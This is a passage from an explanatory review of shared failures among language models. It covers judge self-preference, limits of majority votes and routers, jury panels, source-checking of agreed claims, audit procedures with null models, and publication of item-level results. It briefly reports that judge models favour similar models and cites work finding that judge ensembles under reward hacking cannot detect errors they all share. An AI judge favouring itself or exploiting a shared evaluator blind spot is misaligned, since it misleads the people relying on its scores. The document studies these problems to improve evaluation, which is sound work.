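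Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to the judge (its CAPA) on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

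Much of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble a good judge. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained significant for each. It was generally weaker for the larger judges. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect measure of accuracy in free text, so differences in ability may still explain part of the remaining correlation.

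*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates favouritism from quality by comparing how different judges treat the same models. Four families of downloadable models judged pairs of one another's answers. Judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. A common measure of favouritism that lacks this comparison correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the models being judged, so it mostly reflected quality.

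Using a judge from another provider should therefore reduce favouritism, but it does not remove the effect of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers.

### The limit on votes and routers

Votes and routers have a ceiling that depends on the all-wrong rate β. If a policy always returns the answer of one member of a group, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β:

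1. On a share β of items, every member is wrong, so whichever answer the policy returns is wrong.
2. It can therefore be right on at most the remaining 1 − β.

A perfect router reaches this limit, so the most any such policy can gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β. For the 15 models in Chen's mix of four older tests, this is 7.7% minus 3.3%, or 4.4 percentage points.

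Chen tried four routers on these questions, and none captured much of that gain:

| Router | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Stronger classifier predicting whether each model will succeed | −9% |
| Classifier predicting the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths | 0% |

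A negative score means the router did worse than always using the best model. GPT-5-mini scored zero because it chose the best model every time. Chen concludes that a question's text gives little indication of which model will be right when the best models disagree.

That may be true, but the test was small. The best model was wrong and another model was right on only 21 of the 480 questions, so the classifiers had few examples to learn from. The 95% confidence interval for the simple classifier ran from −67% to 50%. A router trained on many thousands of questions from one field might do better.

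A majority vote can fail even when β is low. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that can produce a new answer. A model that reads several faulty solutions might combine their correct steps. A program that runs code or searches documents can add information that no member had.

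### Do panels beat single judges?

Claims that panels beat single judges depend on whether the comparison is with an average judge, the best judge or some other model. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, reported that a panel of three small models from different companies outperformed GPT-4 at about a seventh of the cost. The judges saw a reference answer and decided whether another model's answer matched it. The table shows their agreement with human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions:

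| Questions | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel easily beat GPT-4, but so did each of its members on Natural Questions. GPT-4 was an unusually weak judge there, partly because it considered facts beyond the reference answer. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel was consistently better than its average member but only about as good as its best one.

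Matching the best member is still useful when you don't know in advance which member that is. Claude 3 Haiku was the best on two of the three sets, and Command R was the best on the third. The panel's errors in estimating accuracy also varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, one of its members.

Later comparisons have also found little or no advantage for panels over their best member. Kohli's panel of nine judges barely beat its best member on one test and lost to it on two. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible trios from five strong small judges. The best trio was right on 89.61% of items, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone. When judges debated, every group did worse than its strongest member.

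Across all 455 possible trios of Chen's 15 models, a majority vote was also less accurate on average than the trio's best member, by 2 points on the mix of older tests and 10 points on MMLU-Pro. A vote can do worse than the best member because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to panels when researchers pick the best member using the same items. Part of that member's lead may then be luck, which a user who has to choose beforehand can't count on. This matters for differences of a fraction of a point but hardly explains a loss of 10 points.

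### The case for combining models

Voting works better when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. Chen compared three votes from different models of similar accuracy with three votes from the best of those models. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated votes. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

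Different inputs can also help, even with a single model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at council meetings with three methods, each using a different selection of examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single method. This is a good sign for voting, but it comes from one narrow task.

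Choosing a group with different mistakes normally requires test questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou's comparison of how models write their chat replies avoids this. It starts from the normalised compression distance between two texts, x and y:

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

C is the length of a text after compression, and xy is the two texts joined. If two replies compress to 500 and 600 bytes separately and to 900 bytes together, the distance is (900 − 500)/600, or 0.67. If the replies had no patterns in common, the joined text would take about 1,100 bytes and the distance would be 1.

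To correct for reply length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each reply 20 times, which changes only their order, and measured the distances again. They removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance predicts. The remainder reflects how the replies are put together, such as shared phrases and sentence patterns.

The result depends on this correction. Without it, pairs with less similar replies shared slightly more mistakes, not fewer. The link between a larger corrected distance and fewer shared mistakes was also weaker with gzip and bzip2, two common compression programs that detect less of a text's structure.

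Tieman and Markou used the corrected distance to rank all 501,942 possible groups of five from their 38 models. They compared the 200 most varied groups with random groups whose members were equally accurate. A group answered a question only if at least three members gave the same answer:

| Per 100 questions | Varied groups | Equally capable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
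| Wrong majority answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The varied groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of five. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.35 to 2.17 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the benefit could be very small. When at least four members had to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The results show that the method can improve the choice of a panel, but not that the panel is better than its best member, because the groups weren't compared with the best single model.

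### Checking agreement against sources

A common safeguard is to accept what all the models agree on and check only their disagreements. This misses every case where they all make the same mistake. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) instead sends the agreed answers for checking when a panel has a record of shared mistakes.

Their panel consists of three small models that decide whether factual claims are true. The method has three steps:

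1. **Test the panel on claims known to be false.** For each pair of judges, calculate the correlation φ between the false claims they accept. Also count how often all three accept the same false claim, and divide this by the rate expected if they erred independently.
2. **Decide whether the panel is risky.** It is risky if the average φ is above 0.15 and unanimous mistakes are more than 1.5 times as common as expected, with statistical significance.
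3. **If it is risky, check every claim that the majority accepts.** The same three judges look at the claim again, this time with a trusted source. Claims that the majority rejected stay rejected.

Zhou and Lin created false claims by altering numbers or names in true ones. The table shows the share of claims that each policy accepted:

| Policy | False claims, altered numbers | False claims, altered names | True claims, number set | True claims, name set |
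|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no sources | 42.7% | 11.9% | 58.1% | 63.9% |
| Unanimity, no sources | 20.1% | 3.5% | 27.3% | 39.4% |
| Sources for disagreements only | 20.1% | 3.5% | 76.2% | 84.1% |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 63.9% |
| Sources for every claim | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With equal numbers of true and false claims, requiring all three judges to agree improved reliability for altered names but not for altered numbers. For names, the share of accepted claims that were true rose from 84% under majority vote to 92% under unanimity. For numbers, it stayed at 58%, even though the panel accepted fewer claims.

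JuryProbe's improvement comes from checking claims against sources. When its test labels a panel risky, the method checks every accepted claim, just as it would under a simple rule of always checking. The test only helps decide when checking is worthwhile. On a set of false claims that contradicted themselves, the test never triggered a source check. This avoided source lookups for about 28% of claims and raised the share of false claims accepted only from 0.9% to 1.3%.

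Sources also have limits. Among the self-contradictory claims, judges who saw a source for every claim accepted 13.8% of the false ones, far more than judges accepted without sources. When a weak search program replaced the trusted sources, JuryProbe still cut the acceptance of false scientific claims from 21.1% to about 2%, but the acceptance of true ones fell from 59.5% to about 30%.

A panel that passes the test may become risky if it later receives different kinds of claims, so Zhou and Lin recommend repeating the test regularly. They don't show that any panel's agreement on naturally occurring claims is safe to accept without sources. A panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims.

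### When agreement is informative

Agreement is informative when models often give the same right answer and seldom the same wrong one. For two models:

probability that an agreed answer is right = both right / (both right + same wrong answer)

In the earlier example, models A and B are both right on 72 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9. When they agree, they are therefore right 89% of the time (72 of 81). If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the figure would be 98%. Disagreement is more informative in this case. The models disagree on 19 questions, and each is right on only 8 of them (42%).

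Agreement is more convincing when there are many possible wrong answers. If the same two models still failed together on 12 questions but gave the same wrong answer on only 2, their agreed answers would be right 97% of the time. Wrong answers can differ in this way on long calculations, but not when several models choose the same wrong formula.

When models are very accurate, their agreement can be highly reliable and still add almost nothing. Suppose two models are each right on 95 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 4 of the 5 that each fails. An answer they agree on is right 95.9% of the time, less than one percentage point more than either model's answer alone. A user might mistake the agreement for strong confirmation.

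Comparing models' answers can expose chance errors but not gaps in what all the models learned. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves a version of this for models trained on one dataset. Suppose a bank's dataset contains 1,000 people, and one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group. There is a 37% chance that the dataset includes nobody from that group. In that case, every model trained on it may reject such applicants, and training more models on the same data won't help.

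On ambiguous and moral questions, agreement among models may mainly indicate how other models would answer. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the leading models agreed more often with one another than with the majority of people, so a second model's agreement was weak evidence that people would agree.

The number of votes to require also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A reviewer of safety-critical code may want unanimous approval, while someone screening for possible problems may want to act on a single warning. When Li and Hai set the threshold according to the seriousness of each mistake and allowed for correlated errors, they reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of that reduction came from weighing the seriousness of mistakes and one-fifth from allowing for the correlations.

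## How can a model's judgement be tested when failures are shared?

Models that share failures can agree on a wrong verdict, so a test of judgement needs correct answers from an independent source. It also needs several versions of each case, because a model may reach the right verdict on one wording and not on another.

A model's judgement is robust if the verdict stays the same under changes that should not matter, changes under those that should, and if the model withholds it when the case does not settle the question. Suppose a model has to say whether Sam did wrong by taking a neighbour's ladder:

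| Version of the case | Robust verdict |
|---|---|
| The neighbour had refused to lend it | Wrong |
| The same, but the ladder is aluminium and the answer options swap places | Wrong |
| The neighbour had told Sam to take it whenever he liked | Not wrong |
| The story does not mention permission | Can't tell |

A model should get credit for a case only if it answers every version correctly. Otherwise, it could get credit for stability by always answering "wrong", or for caution by always answering "can't tell".

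Existing tests cover parts of this definition. Golsefid tested whether models keep their answers after irrelevant changes and decline unanswerable problems, while Sauter and Schirmer changed morally relevant facts. A model that agrees with people on the original case doesn't necessarily respond to changes as they do. On the 20 dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer also gave to people, GPT-4o-mini leaned the same way as people on 65%, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, did so on only 35%. Yet when the researchers added a description of suffering, the small model's shifts followed people's at least as closely as GPT-4o-mini's did, with a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.50. Twenty dilemmas are too few to say which model responds to changes more as people do, but agreement on the original case and response to changes need separate tests.

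### A test procedure

1. Choose items separately for ambiguous, social and multi-step tasks, and draw them from the cases that the models will meet in use. Items that someone kept because a model had failed them will exaggerate shared failure.
2. Ask several people to label each item without seeing any model's answer, and keep all the labels, not just the majority's. Do the same for the changed versions, because people may disagree about whether a change matters. Some think a family tie excuses a broken promise, for example, and others don't.
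3. Give the items to several models from several providers, several times each, and save the replies. Decide beforehand how many wrong runs count as a failure.
4. Have experts re-check every item that all the models fail, mixed with items that some models passed, so that the experts can't tell which is which.
5. Vary the wording, the order of the options, the irrelevant details and the morally relevant facts.
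6. Report joint failure for each pair of models and the all-wrong rate β for the group, with intervals.
7. Compare the results with at least two null models.

The re-check should cover the test's software as well as the answer key. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 company reports for debt covenants (conditions a borrower has to meet) that set a numerical limit. Two other models then read 420 of the reports in full, and Gun settled their disagreements. In 16 of the 220 reports where all four models had found no limit, this second reading found one. Gun estimates that the four models were wrong in about 5% of all the reports where they agreed there was no limit (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%).

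The software or the prompt caused all 16 misses, so replacing the models would not have fixed any of them. In five cases the software had not shown the models the passage, and in eight the prompt had not asked for that kind of clause. In two, the limit was a formula, but the software counted only plain numbers. In the last, all four models found the clause, but the software rejected their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break.

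Such faults are easy to miss. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes several on two leaderboards, including a grader that never ran and a cost that the software counted twice. Both looked like ordinary results. A re-grading that had reconstructed the wrong test conditions also looked ordinary, so re-gradings need to be checked too.

The altered versions also need checking, since a careless paraphrase can change the right answer. Golsefid accepted a paraphrase only if it kept every number and a language model judged that it still implied the original, then graded each version by how much the text had changed rather than how much change was requested. A language model may approve a faulty version that the tested models misread in the same way, so people should check at least the versions that every model fails.

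### A worked audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives 300 items, 100 of each kind, to four models from four providers. Each model answers every item five times and fails an item if at least three of its answers are wrong. On ambiguous and moral items, an answer counts as wrong only if fewer than 10% of the human labellers chose it.

All four models fail 24 items. Experts find that nine of these have bad answer keys, and a check of the other 276 items finds no faults. Removing these nine leaves 15 shared failures among 291 items, so β is 15/291, or 5.2%.

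The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that fit this count. Its lower limit is the rate at which 15 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 15 or fewer would:

P(15 or more failures in 291 items, if β = 2.9%) = 0.025

P(15 or fewer failures in 291 items, if β = 8.4%) = 0.025

The 95% interval for β is 2.9% to 8.4%. If the experts were wrong about all nine keys, β would be 24/300, or 8.0%, with an interval of 5.2% to 11.7%.

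| Kind of task | Failed by all | Removed | Remaining rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 9 | 5 | 4/95 = 4.2% | 1% to 10% |
| Social and moral | 10 | 3 | 7/97 = 7.2% | 3% to 14% |
| Multi-step | 5 | 1 | 4/99 = 4.0% | 1% to 10% |

The rate looks highest for social and moral items, but the intervals overlap so much that the audit can't rank the three kinds. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. Accurate models make this harder because they seldom all fail on the same item. Tieman and Markou studied items that all five models in a group failed. They had to leave out the school mathematics test GSM8K because too few groups had enough of these items.

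Each model in the example fails 73 of the 291 items, about 25%, and each pair shares 36 failures. At least one model in a pair fails on 110 items. Joint failure, the share of those items that both models fail, is 36/110, or 33%, with an interval of 24% to 42% for a single pair. The phi correlation between the two models' failures is about 0.32.

The evaluator compares the 15 shared failures with the number expected under three null models. If the errors were independent, all four language models would fail about 0.25⁴ of the 291 items, or one item. If difficulty for people were the only link between the errors, the evaluator could use the human labels to pick out the hard items. Suppose 58 items are hard, and each language model fails 45% of them and 20% of the other 233. All four would then be expected to fail 58 × 0.45⁴ + 233 × 0.20⁴ items, or about three.

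For the third null model, difficulty varies between items just enough to produce the observed φ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the chance that M models all fail when each has an error rate e:

k = 1/φ − 1

chance that all fail = product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of (ek + j)/(k + j)

For the four models this is 0.25 × 0.49 × 0.61 × 0.69, or 0.052, which again gives 15 items.

| Null model | Expected number that all four fail | Observed |
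|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 15 |
| Difficulty for people | 3 | 15 |
| Difficulty inferred from the models' own overlap | 15 | 15 |

The models' failures are therefore far from independent, and how hard the questions are for people explains little of the overlap. The last null model fits perfectly, but it would count a flaw shared by all four language models as question difficulty. Its fit shows only that the four fail together about as often as the overlap between pairs would predict.

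On items like these, these four models all fail together somewhere between 3% and 8% of the time, so no vote or router that picks one of their answers could be right more than about 97% of the time. Mixing the models could still help a lot, because on 58 of the 73 items that at least one model fails, another is right. The audit doesn't show that the models share a flaw in reasoning, or that a fifth model would fail the 15 items that all four failed. The evaluator should run those 15 again, since the models may have failed some of them together only by chance.

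### A real audit of cancer decisions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,586 decisions taken from cancer treatment guidelines. No model was fully right on 567 of them (35.7%). Only nine (0.6%) got a completely wrong answer from every model, because the scoring program often gave partial credit. The rate of shared failure therefore depends almost entirely on whether a partly right answer counts as a failure. Most partial answers to the 567 unsolved items were poor, with an average content score of 0.09 out of 1, so 35.7% is the better estimate of how often the models all fail.

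The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of decision. Every model fell short of a fully correct answer on 77% of the items where the patient had to move to another section of the guideline, compared with 22% of those about choosing between permitted options. The right response to about 84% of the guideline items was to ask for more information before acting, so the test largely measured whether models would hold off on a verdict. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too soon on about 21% of items, and the other seven models did so on 4% to 8%.

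The test also included 419 items from published reports of colorectal cancer cases, and no model was fully right on 278 of these. Two oncologists who had not seen the models' answers re-checked the answer keys of 80 unsolved items, and both rejected only two. This is good evidence that bad keys don't explain the failures on guideline items, but weak evidence for the case reports, which supplied only three of the 80. The key for each case report was the treatment the patient's doctor had chosen, so a model that recommended another reasonable treatment would have failed.

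### Why rankings hide a common failure

Suppose three models get 80, 75 and 70 of 100 items right. Adding 25 items that all three fail lowers their scores to 64%, 60% and 56% but doesn't change their order, so the ranking doesn't reveal the shared failures. Asking people which of two replies is better has the same weakness. If both replies contain the same mistake, people will choose based on something else, such as clarity.

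Gun gives a general version of this argument. Each model's result is the true value plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own. When one subtracts one model's result from another's, the true value and the shared error both cancel:

result A − result B = A's own error − B's own error

In the study of company reports, counting loan agreements attached to the reports raised the share that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points, so comparing the models with each other would barely have revealed the shift. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that judge models' scores can't reveal an error they all share without an outside reference or further assumptions.

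Common ways of filtering test questions can also remove evidence of shared failure. Test designers often prefer questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and a question that every model fails can't do that. When Ye and colleagues compared 21 models on 359 bioengineering questions, they left out the 27 on which all the models had the same result. Every model got 26 of these right and the remaining one wrong. Leaving out such questions is reasonable for studying how models differ, but a study of shared failure has to report them.

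Contradictions can expose some shared failures without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. From the contradictions alone, we would know that the models share an error in at least 6% of pairs.

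The other four errors stay hidden if the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in writing. The check could also be useful for moral questions, because a model that accepts both "Sam did wrong" and "Sam did not do wrong" has made a mistake whichever is right.

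### Outside references

Human experts can recognise a failure that every model shares, but they also disagree with each other. Gun describes a test in which two experts judged whether 100 replacement quotations kept the meaning of the originals, and they disagreed on 17. Two language models agreed on 86 of the same 100, but on six of those, both experts had chosen a different label from the models. On moral questions, there may be no experts whose verdict everyone accepts. The best reference is then a large set of labels from people of varied backgrounds, which records what people think without establishing who is right.

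A stronger model is a poor substitute for an expert. In another part of Gun's study, a leading Anthropic model disagreed with the unanimous answer of twelve other models on 11 documents. Gun read all 11 and found that the Anthropic model was wrong on seven, the twelve were wrong on two, and the other two were unclear.

Checkable outcomes work well for multi-step problems, because a tester can run a program or put a number back into an equation without asking anyone's opinion. Some social items can be checked in a similar way by asking the person who made a remark whether it was sarcastic, although they may misremember or be tactful. Someone who asked to move a meeting to "next Friday" can say which date they meant, but this doesn't show that the wording made the date clear, so a model that asked for clarification may still have responded best.

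Formal verification uses a program to check that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Jo and colleagues have published versions of their own proofs for one such program, Lean. Formal verification can catch an error that every model misses, but only after someone has translated the question into exact terms, and the program doesn't check that the translation is faithful. If the question is ambiguous, the translator has to choose one reading. The method doesn't apply to most social questions, because no set of axioms determines, for example, whether a joke was unkind.

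Forecasts can be tested against what later happens, provided that the models haven't already seen the outcome. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, they may have seen it for about a quarter of the questions. Outcomes are a less reliable test of decisions, since a sensible choice can turn out badly, and they are even less reliable for moral judgements. For example, a friend's forgiving a guest who skipped the wedding doesn't settle whether the guest was right to skip it.

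### Reporting guidelines

Jo and colleagues offer guidelines for measuring whether models agree more than they should. Researchers should first justify their choice of models, questions and null models. They should choose null models for theoretical reasons, deciding which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary and which to study. They should then compare results across null models and investigate any differences. In the invented audit, the evaluator would have to decide in advance whether to treat a weakness common to all four models as question difficulty or as what the audit is meant to detect.

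Other researchers can repeat such an analysis only if they have the result for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the items, the test conditions, and every response with its score. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

One of its examples is a test of simple deduction, with questions such as what Emily fears if she is a wolf and wolves fear mice. When the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, items with the same animal as the answer mostly ended up together. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 items with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Success therefore depended partly on which animal a model tended to name, which an average score would not show.

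The main objection to publishing items is that developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. The paper suggests delaying publication, restricting access or keeping some items private. To measure β, evaluators could straight away publish a table of which model failed which item and release the items later, but nobody could check the answer keys until the items were released.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format for evaluation results and have built a public collection covering more than 22,000 models. The format records test conditions, which can change scores substantially. LLaMA 65B, an older model, scored 63.7 on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. Results for individual items are optional, so contributors can follow the format and still leave out the data needed to measure shared failures.

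Some evaluators already follow much of this advice. The HELM leaderboard publishes results for each item, and Zhang and colleagues have released the models' raw answers along with the oncologists' checks. Chen comes closest to following all of the advice. The study publishes each model's result on each problem, reports β with Clopper-Pearson intervals and compares it with several null models. However, all of those null models are fitted to the failures of the models under test, so the study doesn't compare the failures with how difficult the problems are for people.
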